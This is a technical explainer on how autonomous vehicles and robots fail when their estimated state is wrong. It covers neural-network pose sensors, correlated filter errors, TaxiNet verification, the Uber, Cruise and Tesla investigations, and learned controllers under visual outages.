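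Software can also check a supposed landing against the vehicle's recent height. A drone that descends at 2 m/s cannot get from 60 m to the ground in a second, so the software should reject a touchdown signal that would require it to. This check would have caught the second Watchkeeper's error at 99 m. But it depends on the height estimate, so it would have missed the false landings of HAKUTO-R Mission 1, whose estimated altitude had reached zero, and Schiaparelli, whose calculated altitude was below ground. The tolerance is also hard to choose. If the Watchkeeper loses its lasers with the master override on, its software accepts touchdown signals from a height of 20 m, to allow for errors in satellite altitude. A limit that loose would not have prevented the 2014 crash, which began below 5 m.

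The software could also withdraw its conclusion that the vehicle has landed if it later rejects the evidence for it. The Watchkeeper's software did not do this. But some range finders give no valid readings very close to the ground, so if an invalid reading were enough to reverse the conclusion, a parked drone might start its motors again.

A multirotor drone can test the conclusion that it has landed before acting on it. If it halves its thrust for 0.2 seconds while hovering, its accelerometer reading falls from 9.8 to 4.9 m/s², and the drone sinks about 10 cm. On the ground, the reading stays at 9.8 because the ground supports the drone's weight. The test would not work for the Watchkeeper in flight, because its wings support its weight. It would also wrongly indicate that a multirotor caught in a tree had landed.

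## Neural networks as sensors: their errors and the road accidents they contributed to

A laser range finder or a gyroscope responds to one physical quantity. A camera records only brightness and colour, so software has to work out positions from its images. Increasingly, that software is a neural network, and a separate filter or controller treats its output as a measurement. The experiments in this section use trained networks for perception, but it is not always clear from published accounts of the road accidents which parts the companies trained.

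### From an image to a pose

In direct regression, a network takes in an image and outputs the pose as a list of numbers. *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Visual Quadrotor Control with Hard Constraints* (Miao, Shen and Mitra, 2025) trained such a network for a small drone that flies through gates indoors. For each of three tracks, a person walked around taking photographs for about five minutes while a motion-capture system recorded the camera's pose. The researchers used 800 to 1,600 of these photographs to build a model that renders the scene from any viewpoint. They then rendered about 10,000 images at random poses and trained the network to recover the pose from each one. The network outputs the sine and cosine of each angle because the angle itself can jump from 359 degrees to 0 when the camera barely moves.

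The other common method uses the network only to mark known points in the image, called keypoints, and then calculates position from them using geometry. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 300 pixels faces a gate 1.5 m wide. At a distance of Z metres the gate appears 300 × 1.5 / Z pixels wide, which is 45 pixels at 10 m. If the network marks the corners one pixel too close together, the calculated distance is 450/44 = 10.23 m. At 20 m the same mistake gives an error of 0.93 m, about four times as large.

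A filter with a fixed noise variance r cannot describe both cases. With keypoints, engineers can calculate a suitable r for each distance and check whether the calculated pose would put the corners where the network marked them. Direct regression allows neither, but it can use the whole scene and still produces a pose estimate when no complete gate is in view.

### Errors that averaging does not remove

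A Kalman filter assumes that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in earlier ones. If so, errors tend to cancel, and the average of N readings has a variance of σ²/N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single reading. But a network's error depends on the image, and successive images are nearly identical. If the network places a drone 30 cm too far left in one frame, it will probably make a similar error in the next.

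Suppose the errors in neighbouring frames have a correlation of ρ, which falls to ρ² for frames two apart, ρ³ for frames three apart, and so on. Adding up the contributions of all pairs of frames gives, for a long series, an average with a variance of about

(σ²/N) · (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.95, the second factor is 1.95/0.05 = 39. The variance is 39 times what it would be under independence, so the true standard deviation is about six times the reported one.

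A hovering drone might use a network that has a typical error of 30 cm and processes 30 frames a second. After 30 seconds, a filter that assumes a constant position has averaged 900 frames and calculates a standard deviation of 30/√900 = 1 cm. The actual standard deviation is about 6 cm, because the 900 frames contain only as much information as 23 independent ones.

A faster camera would make the filter more overconfident without making it more accurate. At 60 frames a second, the correlation between neighbouring frames rises to √0.95, or about 0.975, and the factor by which the filter underestimates its error variance doubles to 78. The filter's estimated error would be 0.7 cm, while its actual error would stay at 6 cm.

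Engineers can compensate by multiplying r by 39, or by using only one frame every second or two. They can also add the network's error to the filter as a slowly changing quantity, like a gyroscope bias, but they then need another sensor to determine its value. Only this last method helps with an error that stays constant while the drone looks at the same scene. A gate also gives little protection, because a persistent error gets past it in the same way as a false satellite signal that shifts slowly.

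Miao and colleagues combined their network's poses with IMU data in a Kalman filter, which cut the average position error in simulation from 43.9 cm to 26 cm. Averaging just three independent readings would reduce the error by about as much, yet the network supplied 20 poses a second. Errors that persisted from one pose to the next would explain the small gain, but so might the filter's settings and its simplified model of the drone's motion.

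### Two plausible answers

Some images fit two quite different poses. Suppose the camera is again 10 m from the gate, but views it from 20 degrees to one side. The nearer upright of the gate then appears 46.2 pixels tall and the farther one 43.9. From 20 degrees to the other side, these heights would be swapped. The evidence for which side the drone is on is therefore a difference of 2.3 pixels, and small errors in marking the corners can reverse it. The calculated position then jumps 6.8 m sideways, from 3.4 m on one side of the gate's axis to 3.4 m on the other.

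A Kalman filter represents its uncertainty as a single range around one best estimate, so it cannot represent two separate answers. If it averages them, it places the drone straight in front of the gate, a position that matches neither answer. If it rejects measurements that are too far from its current estimate, it keeps whichever answer is closer to that estimate, even when the estimate is wrong.

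Direct regression can have the same problem in a less visible form. Engineers usually train such networks to minimise squared error, and when an image fits two poses equally well, the midpoint between them has the smallest expected squared error. The network may therefore output a pose that is wrong in either case, without a jump that the filter could detect. Miao and colleagues did see abrupt jumps between frames, which they attribute to conditions such as motion blur and ambiguous viewpoints.

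A network can also output its own value of r for each image, but it learns to do so from its training images, so the value may be wrong in fog, in glare or when a wall has been repainted. Suppose the filter's predicted variance is 0.10 m² and the network's position is off by 1 m. If the network gives r as 0.01 m², the gain is 0.91 and the filter's estimate moves 91 cm in the wrong direction. With a realistic r of 1 m², it would move 9 cm.

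### TaxiNet and the search for failures

TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing, has become a standard test of how such errors affect a moving vehicle. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a camera on the aircraft's right wing points forward along the runway. From each image, a network estimates how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and how far its heading deviates from it. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, and researchers tested this in 30-second runs in the flight simulator X-Plane, varying conditions such as the starting position and heading.

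*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows how much the network's errors depend on lighting. It divides offset and heading into classes and counts how often the network picks the right ones. In the published extracts from these counts, which cover four combinations of offset and heading, the network was right for 91 per cent of bright images but only 39 per cent of dark ones.

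The errors on dark images were also systematic. The network assigned 62 per cent of these images to a single combination, which was correct for only 16 per cent of them. Most of these mistakes indicated a heading error that the aircraft did not have. A controller would respond by repeatedly steering in the same direction, and averaging more frames would only raise a filter's confidence in the false heading.

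The same study also limits the probability of failure over a whole run. It looks for a condition on the aircraft's likely states under which the chance of failing at the next step is at most ε in any of the lighting scenarios. The condition must also still hold after the step, provided that the aircraft has not failed. The limit then applies at every step, even if the light changes on the way. Over n steps, the chance of failure is at most

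1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

This grows quickly, so an ε of 0.001 still allows a failure rate of up to 26 per cent over 300 steps.

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) mapped the starting positions from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway, once with the network and once with a controller that received the true state. Any starting position that was unsafe only with the network revealed an estimation failure. Most of these positions were near the edges of the runway. The results also depended on how far along the runway the aircraft started, and some failures came from having the camera on one side of the aircraft.

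A follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), varied the time of day and the cloud cover. The aircraft's evening shadow on the runway made little difference, and the aircraft taxied successfully under an overcast morning sky. Well-lit runway markings caused failures, which an engineer would have missed by testing only in dim light because it looked harder.

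Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that proving a network robust for one image does not show what happens over many steps. Their method searches for the most likely sequence of small image disturbances that makes a taxiing aircraft fail, and it found more likely sequences than the methods they compared it with. A disturbance that shifts the position estimate by a few centimetres is harmless if it happens once, but it can push the aircraft off course if it recurs in the same direction.

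Formal proofs are also difficult because nobody can write down an equation for every image a camera might take. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a trained image generator and prove properties of the combined system. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests how faithful such generators are by comparing the network's estimates from generated images with its estimates from real images not used to train the generator. It runs this test for taxiing and emergency braking, but attempts a proof only for braking, a benchmark that was still unsolved. Such a proof applies only to images the generator can produce, so it does not cover a kind of glare missing from the generator's training data.

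### Why the average error misleads

Developers commonly judge a pose network by its average error on test images, which is a poor predictor of how often a vehicle will fail. In drone experiments that illustrate this, Miao and colleagues fed the filtered poses to a controller that normally receives the true state, and flew ten simulated laps of each four-gate track.

| Track | Average position error | Gates passed using the estimate | Gates passed using the true state |
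|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 21.8 cm | 90% | 100% |
| U-turn | 32.3 cm | 52.5% | 100% |
| Figure-8 | 24.0 cm | 20% | 100% |

The drone missed four out of five gates on the figure-8, even though its position error there was only slightly larger than on the circle and much smaller than on the U-turn. The gates had a radius of 38 cm and the drone was 34 cm across at its widest, which left a margin of about 21 cm on each side. A sideways error can cause a crash at a gate, whereas an error of the same size along the direction of flight hardly matters.

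The conditions of measurement matter too. The researchers recorded the average errors while the controller was flying with the true state, so the drone stayed close to its intended path. When it flies on its own estimates, an error takes it off that path, where the camera may have a worse view and the network may make larger errors. Miao and colleagues considered this arrangement too unsafe to try on the real drone. (They built a different controller that also received the images, which avoided these failures in simulation.)

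The timing of errors has a similar effect in taxiing. Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's offset from the centreline ten times a second, and a controller moves the aircraft back towards the line at 0.5 m/s for each metre of estimated offset. If the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 m, the aircraft wanders by only about 16 cm, because successive steering corrections largely cancel. If the error is always 1 m to the left, the aircraft settles 1 m to the right of the line. Testing the network on single images would give the same typical error in both cases.

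A network can have a much lower average error than another and still be more dangerous. For example, a network might be exact everywhere except near the edge of the runway, where it mistakes the edge line for the centreline, an error of 10 m. If 2 per cent of the test images come from that region, the average error is 20 cm. But whenever the aircraft strays there, the controller steers it onto the edge line and keeps it there.

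### The Uber crash in Tempe

A self-driving car has to estimate the state of other road users as well as its own. Its software combines successive detections of an object into a track, which contains the object's position, velocity and usually a class such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never correctly predicted her path.

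NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains the software's behaviour but does not identify which parts Uber had trained. The car carried a lidar, eight radars and 11 cameras. The software combined their data, classified each object and predicted its path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was to continue along that lane.

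Two design choices made misclassification much more harmful. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its previous positions, so it had no basis for calculating a velocity. If the class was "other", the software assigned the object no goal and treated it as stationary. The table is based on the NTSB's reconstruction.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
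| 5.6 | Vehicle | None that crosses the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
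| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the woman would have covered nearly 8 m in the 5.6 seconds. Two positions a second apart would have shown that she was crossing the road. But each change of class had the same effect as restarting a filter with no velocity, and when the class persisted, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road except at a crosswalk. It might still have predicted the crossing from her movement, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

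At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer to the right of what it treated as a stationary object, although she was walking in that direction. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer steer around her, and it registered an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, as designed. The delay was meant to allow time for the software to verify the hazard and for the operator to take over, but the operator received no alert when it began. Uber had added the delay because it feared false alarms and needlessly violent manoeuvres.

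When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limits Uber had set. The software was not designed to brake hard only to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The wrong path prediction was an estimation failure. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, and the simulated car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. This version kept an object's previous positions when the object was reclassified, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber ran the simulation itself. Because the new software also differed in other ways, the result does not isolate the effect of discarding the position history.

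The NTSB listed the operator's distraction first among the causes. Her job was to watch the road and intervene, but for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and did not look up until about 1 second before it. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

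The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and too few measures against complacency, a well-known effect of monitoring automation for long periods. Several months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the built-in system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the rest. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

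### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. It detected the collision but misjudged where on the car it had happened, then drove off again and dragged her about 6 m.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated the taxi's behaviour for Cruise, which published a redacted version of the analysis (Cruise, 2024). The analysis attributes the second movement to the following sequence, timed from the taxi's impact with the pedestrian.

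1. The collision-detection software registered an impact. To find out where on the car it had occurred, the software looked up the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the contact.
2. The pedestrian was lying on the road, where the car's own body hid most of her from the lidars. They could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so her track did not match her real position. The software concluded that she had hit the side of the car.
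3. After a frontal impact of this kind, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. For a side impact, the rules called for a less drastic response, which was to pull over in the outermost lane.
4. The car came to rest after 1.78 seconds. It was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the lane edge mislabelled, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.
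5. At 1.83 seconds the car began to move again, and it reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h).
6. The pedestrian's body impeded the left rear wheel. By 5.8 seconds, the mismatch between its rotation and that of the other wheels had put the car into a fault state that required it to stop, and it came to rest at 8.8 seconds.

The classification of the pedestrian had also become intermittent before the impact, but Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did afterwards, because the collision rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The same rules would have kept the car where it was if it had estimated her position correctly, so this too was an estimation failure. Exponent lists the mislabelled map, another wrong input, as a contributing factor.

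The software had concluded that the impact was from the side, and like the latches in the previous section, this conclusion did not change with later evidence. The front wheel had run over the pedestrian 0.23 seconds after first contact. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. It eventually stopped the car because of the wheel speeds, without having recognised that a person was underneath.

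Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, a safety engineer's reading of the published reports, puts more weight on what the car had already observed. Its software had tracked a pedestrian until a few moments before the impact and then lost her, so in Koopman's view the car should not have moved without a remote operator's approval. It waited only a twentieth of a second, which was too short for an operator to intervene. Koopman also warns that Cruise commissioned the reports while trying to regain regulators' trust, and recommends assuming that they present the company as favourably as possible. Even so, Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

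The official description of the defect is consistent with the analysis. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles in November 2023 because the vehicles might pull over after a collision when they should remain stationary. Cruise said this could happen with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

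NHTSA is also investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), fails to detect when its cameras no longer provide a clear view. FSD relies on neural networks and cameras, without radar or lidar, and requires a driver who is ready to take over, so it must detect poor visibility early enough to warn that driver. When glare washes out an image, the network still produces an output, which may wrongly indicate that the road is empty.

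NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in reduced visibility in October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that it closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 and describes the problem as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which could lead it to seek a recall, according to a Bloomberg report in TTNews. The investigation now covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents (Jalopnik, *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*), including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

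In the crashes NHTSA first reviewed, FSD either did not detect that common road conditions were impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. After reviewing Tesla's responses, the agency added more crashes in similar surroundings (NHTSA, 2026). In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is a more serious problem than a missing warning, because with a reliable track of the vehicle ahead, the software could have braked without the driver's help.

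Tesla updated its detection of poor visibility after the fatal crash, but analysis showed that the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents. Tesla also said that limits in its data prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

Critics, including Jalopnik, argue that radar would have helped, since fog and glare hardly affect it. Tesla stopped using it in 2021, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote at the time that radar had reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. In a filter with correct noise values, adding a second sensor cannot make the estimate less certain. For example, combining a camera measurement with a variance of 1 m² and an independent radar measurement with a variance of 4 m² gives an estimate with a variance of 0.8 m². Musk's objection could still apply if the software gave radar too much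 weight or acted on its false echoes. The filter gives radar more weight when the cameras are degraded only if the software detects the problem and raises the camera variance.

The latest official step is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July. According to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 that cites the news site Electrek, the agency asked for material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It also asked about a 2024 change that turned the degraded-performance warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. Tesla had until 12 August to reply.

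The investigation was still open in early December 2026, and NHTSA had not published a conclusion about what caused the crashes. The agency's remaining work includes examining six more recent incidents that may be related, and studying how well the updated software detects poor visibility and which cars can receive it.

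## What learned controllers do when the estimated pose is lost or wrong

In this section, the neural network is the controller, a learned policy that turns an estimated state into commands, rather than the source of the measurements as in the previous section. The evidence comes from simulations and laboratory robots, not accident investigations.

### Training on the exact state

Engineers often train such a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. At each step the simulator passes the machine's state to the policy, the policy returns a command, and the simulator calculates the next state and a reward. Training adjusts the network towards commands that earn more reward.

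A policy trained on the simulator's own state never receives a wrong input. When the input places a drone 1 m to the left of its target, the drone really is there, so a prompt correction earns more reward than a cautious one. The policy normally receives no covariance either, so it can't respond more cautiously when the filter's uncertainty is large.

A conventional linear controller uses its input just as literally. Take a drone that moves along a line and should stay at zero, with a controller that commands an acceleration (in m/s²) of

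u = −4p̂ − 4v̂

where p̂ and v̂ are the estimated position and velocity. How far a learned policy behaves differently depends on the kind of error.

A constant position bias gives both controllers a constant offset, as with the drone in the first section that held 8 m instead of 10. The laws of motion are the same at the shifted position, so a learned policy that reaches the target with a correct estimate still flies its usual path, but with a displacement that may be harmless over a field and is not in a doorway.

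A frozen estimate is worse. If it sticks at 0.1 m and zero velocity, the linear controller commands −0.4 m/s² for as long as the fault lasts, and after 5 seconds the drone has moved 5 m and is flying at 2 m/s. A policy without memory also produces a constant command from a constant input, so the drone flies away in much the same way.

The two controllers differ most after a large jump. If the estimate jumps by 3 m, the linear controller's command changes by 12 m/s². The motors may not be able to deliver that, but an engineer can calculate the change beforehand and cap it. If a policy's training flights never went more than 1 m from the target, its output at 3 m depends on weights fitted to other inputs, and could be a firm correction or a command that flips the drone. If the policy also receives earlier states, it gets a history in which the drone moved 3 m in one step at almost zero velocity,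 which never occurred in the simulator.

Slow drift keeps the inputs in the familiar range, so the policy simply follows it. (A later section describes a humanoid robot that chased its own drifting position.)

### An eight-second blackout and a dark zone

Zhang and Jiao (2026), in *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages*, gave learned and conventional controllers the same estimator and took away its camera images. They simulated a 31-gram quadrotor that flew once round a circle of 1 m radius at 0.19 m/s. The drone navigated by visual-inertial odometry (VIO), with two cameras and an IMU. Each flight had one of two outages:

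- In the timed blackout, the images stopped for 8 seconds, wherever the drone was.
- In the dark zone, the images stopped while the drone was inside a 1.35 m stretch of the route. At normal speed the crossing takes 7 seconds.

During an outage, the estimator had only IMU data, and its position error grew to about 8 cm after 4 seconds and 25 to 30 cm after 7. Zhang and Jiao ran ten configurations on 48 scenes, twice for each of the two outages, for a total of 1,920 flights. To complete a flight, the drone had to pass four checkpoints in time and finish within 30 cm of the route, with vision restored and a position estimate accurate to 15 cm. Hard failures included hitting the ground, tilting by more than 80 degrees and straying more than 2 m from the commanded position.

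The table gives the results without any recovery system, out of 96 flights for each outage.

| Controller | Type | Timed blackouts completed | Dark zones completed | Hard failures (timed, zone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | Not learned | 70 | 69 | 7, 6 |
| L1-MPPI | Not learned | 71 | 67 | 9, 3 |
| SimpleFlight | Learned | 66 | 78 | 12, 4 |
| DATT-L1 | Learned | 57 | 67 | 2, 3 |
| LOTF | Learned | 13 | 27 | 12, 3 |

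MPPI (model predictive path integral control) simulates 4,096 possible command sequences at every step and combines them, giving the better ones more weight. L1-MPPI adds a running estimate of outside disturbances. SimpleFlight is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and DATT-L1 combines a learned policy with a disturbance estimate. LOTF is a policy trained by a different method, which uses the simulator's equations to calculate directly how each policy weight affects the flight. It can keep adjusting its policy in the air, but the figures in the table are for the fixed version.

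### Whether the estimate or the policy failed

SimpleFlight completed four fewer flights than MPPI in the timed blackout and nine more in the dark zone. DATT-L1 did somewhat worse than both in the timed blackout, but even there the margins of error overlap. Each result comes from 96 flights, so the 95 per cent interval for each controller's worse result spans nearly 20 percentage points.

The controllers are very different but had similar results, which suggests that the estimate they shared caused most of the failures. With working cameras or milder outages (a 4-second blackout or a 0.58 m dark zone), SimpleFlight and DATT-L1 completed all 144 flights and MPPI completed 143, so all three could fly the route when the estimate was good enough. By the test in the first section, their failures in the longer outages were mostly estimation failures.

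Zhang and Jiao counted a flight as completed only if its final estimate was accurate, so some flights with bad estimates failed by definition. They also counted completions without that requirement, and the numbers hardly changed. By that count, SimpleFlight completed 68 timed blackouts and 80 dark zones, DATT-L1 completed 58 and 71, and MPPI completed 73 and 76.

MPPI and the learned policies both act as if the estimated state were exact, so the similarity between them doesn't show that learned policies handle false states well. Before the images returned, the estimate mostly drifted by a few tens of centimetres, the sort of error that affects a network and a linear controller alike. Large, sudden jumps in the estimate would have tested the learned policies more strictly.

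The policies failed in different ways. SimpleFlight had 12 hard failures in the timed blackout and DATT-L1 had only two, although DATT-L1 completed fewer flights. In most of DATT-L1's incomplete flights, the aircraft stayed in the air but was slow to return to the route or regain an accurate estimate. Zhang and Jiao chose each policy's settings by trying several on separate scenes. The chosen version of DATT-L1 capped the position error at 0.5 m before passing it to the network and limited the commanded thrust and rotation rates. These limits may explain why it had so few hard failures, but the study did not test them separately.

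LOTF's result probably has a different cause. Zhang and Jiao left it out of the flights with working cameras, so its rate without an outage is unknown. They note that its policy receives no input for time or progress along the route. In a separate check, LOTF's in-flight adjustments made the drone swing 10 to 36 cm towards and away from the centre of the circle, even in a simulator with an exact, constant disturbance, so better pose estimates would not have prevented the swing. Zhang and Jiao had also retrained LOTF for their drone and rewritten its in-flight learning, so the result may partly reflect their version.

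LOTF completed only six dark zones when its in-flight learning was paused during outages, against 15 when it kept learning, which suggests that learning from false states was not the problem. Its learning targets came from IMU readings and commands, so the drifting position did not corrupt them directly. Whether a controller is learned predicts little about its performance here. In the timed blackout, LOTF completed 53 fewer flights than SimpleFlight, which is also learned, while SimpleFlight completed only four fewer than MPPI.

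### Stopping, backing up and finding the scene again

A drone that loses its images can't tell whether it is in a timed blackout or a dark zone, and the two require opposite responses. In extra flights on the same scenes, Zhang and Jiao used MPPI to make the drone stop and hover until vision returned. The drone completed 93 of 96 flights with timed blackouts, with two hard failures. It completed none of the 96 flights with dark zones, and hovering caused 13 hard failures. The drone stopped about 20 cm inside the zone, where images could not return unless it moved, and the IMU error kept growing while it hovered.

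In the flight records, the IMU error grew at a similar rate whatever the drone did. After 4 seconds it differed by no more than 1 cm between two controllers, although one had rotated the drone back and forth far more vigorously. The records therefore do not support the idea that hovering succeeded in the timed blackout because a still drone builds up less error.

The difference arose when the images came back. A drone that has stayed near the same spot sees familiar scenery again, so the VIO system can tie the new estimate to the old one. This left only 2 to 8 per cent of the error, so an error of 30 cm would shrink to about 2 cm or less. A drone that has flown on sees unfamiliar scenery, so the system can't use it to correct the drift that built up without images. Some of these flights still regained a good estimate beyond the zone, but others developed a large error when the images returned.

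Zhang and Jiao's recovery module makes use of this. It leaves the controller's weights alone and changes only the path the controller receives and, in some versions, the position. It works in these steps:

1. If the estimator accepts no image for 0.15 seconds, the module brakes the drone.
2. It sends the drone back along its recorded path for about 0.5 m.
3. If vision returns on the way back, the module treats the outage as a dark zone. It lets the estimate settle, rejoins the route and flies straight through the next time.
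4. If vision does not return, the drone hovers, which is the right response to a timed blackout. After 6 seconds it continues along the route.

The drone regained vision by backing up in at least 93 of the 96 dark-zone flights. Backing up also shortens the time the drone flies without a correction, because it then starts the crossing with a fresh estimate.

| Controller and additions | Timed blackouts completed | Dark zones completed | Hard failures in both (of 192) |
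|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI with module | 70 → 92 | 69 → 70 | 13 → 7 |
| MPPI with module and map | 70 → 93 | 69 → 85 | 13 → 1 |
| SimpleFlight with module | 66 → 94 | 78 → 83 | 16 → 4 |
| DATT-L1 with module (no height correction) | 57 → 78 | 67 → 67 | 5 → 0 |

SimpleFlight completed 28 more timed blackouts with the same network because the drone waited where its estimator could recover. This is the study's best evidence that the estimate caused the failures.

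In the dark zone, the module alone made no clear difference to completions, since the drone still had to cross in the dark and come out among unfamiliar scenery. The map helped there by matching new images with landmarks recorded before the outage and correcting the position. But a map also has errors. On recordings from real drone flights, it raised the typical error after a 1-second blackout from 9 to 16 cm and lowered it after a 4-second blackout from 20 to 17 cm.

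The module also delays the drone by 9 to 14 seconds on a 32-second flight, and flying backwards blind is safe only if nothing is in the way. The 0.5 m retreat suits a very slow drone. Zhang and Jiao calculate that at 1.75 times the test speed, the drone could need all 0.5 m to stop. They tested one circular route in simulation, with images that vanished completely and an IMU with no initial bias. Blur or glare would be harder to handle, because the estimator might keep accepting bad images, in which case the module would never start.

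### Robot hands that cover the object

A robot hand that turns an object also needs an estimate of the object's pose, but its fingers often hide the object from the cameras. In the classic experiment, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), OpenAI trained its Dactyl system entirely in simulation. A five-fingered hand turned a block to one target orientation after another until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes.

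The researchers supplied the block's pose either from a marker-based motion-capture system or from a neural network that used three ordinary cameras. On real images, the network was typically wrong by 5 degrees and 9 mm. They also trained some policies without adding noise to the simulated state. The table gives the median number of successes in a row, with each median taken from ten trials.

| Source of the pose | Noise during training | No noise during training |
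|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 13 | 8.5 |
| Cameras | 11.5 | 3.5 |

The policy trained with noise did nearly as well with cameras as with motion capture. Training without the noise cut the camera result by more than two thirds, as one would expect if a policy trained on exact states responds to every error in its input. The numbers are rough because individual trials of the same policy ranged from 1 to 50, and the researchers ran the camera tests at a different time from the others. Even in the camera tests, the hand relied on motion-capture markers to track its fingertips.

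Andrychowicz and colleagues mostly describe mechanical failures. For example, the hand often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down, and an edge of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole.

NVIDIA's *DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022) used three cameras and no markers, with a cheaper four-fingered hand. On its best day, the policy averaged 27.8 consecutive successes, against 15.2 for Dactyl with cameras, and its longest run was 112. Dactyl's trials stopped at 50 successes, and with the same limit DeXtreme's average would have been 23.1. The hands were also different, so the comparison is only rough.

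DeXtreme's estimate of the cube's pose sometimes jumped when the fingers covered the cube. The researchers worried that a jump would also corrupt the policy's memory, which carries information from one step to the next. During training, they therefore replaced the cube's pose with a random one in up to 30 per cent of steps. A policy that acted on every reported pose would keep losing reward, so training favoured one that could keep working despite a false reading.

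The policy's behaviour caused some of the bad estimates. The best policies tended to enclose the cube in the hand's fingers, which hid its lettered faces from every camera. In the simulator, the pose came from the physics software even when no camera could have seen the cube, so hiding it did not hurt the policy's performance there. Handa and colleagues found that the policy worked despite the resulting errors and still performed best overall, but they had no motion-capture version to compare with. OpenAI had later reached an average of 32 successes with motion capture and more varied training. Handa and colleagues could not say whether pose errors, too little variety in training or a faulty thumb kept their policy from consistently matching that average.

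### Trackers that stay wrong

Newer systems handle many more objects, and several use FoundationPose, a ready-made network that tracks an object's pose. In *SimToolReal*, Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to pick up and use unfamiliar tools such as hammers and brushes, and tested it in 120 real trials. The policy receives a new FoundationPose estimate 30 times a second. The researchers added noise and delay to the pose in training, but a trial still fails if the tracker loses the tool.

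This tracker's pose estimate may stay wrong after the object comes back into view. *VICON* (2026) tested FoundationPose on objects in human hands, with no robot policy involved. The tracker was wrong in 38.8 per cent of the frames in which the object was clearly visible, and in all but two of those frames the error began earlier, when the hand covered the object. FoundationPose refines its previous estimate without rechecking it against the image. The hovering drone's VIO system, by contrast, removed most of its error as soon as familiar scenery came into view.

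Average accuracy can hide occasional large errors and lost poses. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) covered stationary objects by varying amounts and measured how far FoundationPose's estimates shifted. Most valid estimates were within 1.5 cm of the estimate for the uncovered object, but when objects were heavily covered, FoundationPose sometimes made large errors or lost the object completely. Adding random noise or a constant offset to the pose in training prepares a policy for the small errors, but does little to prepare it for a pose that is missing or several seconds old.

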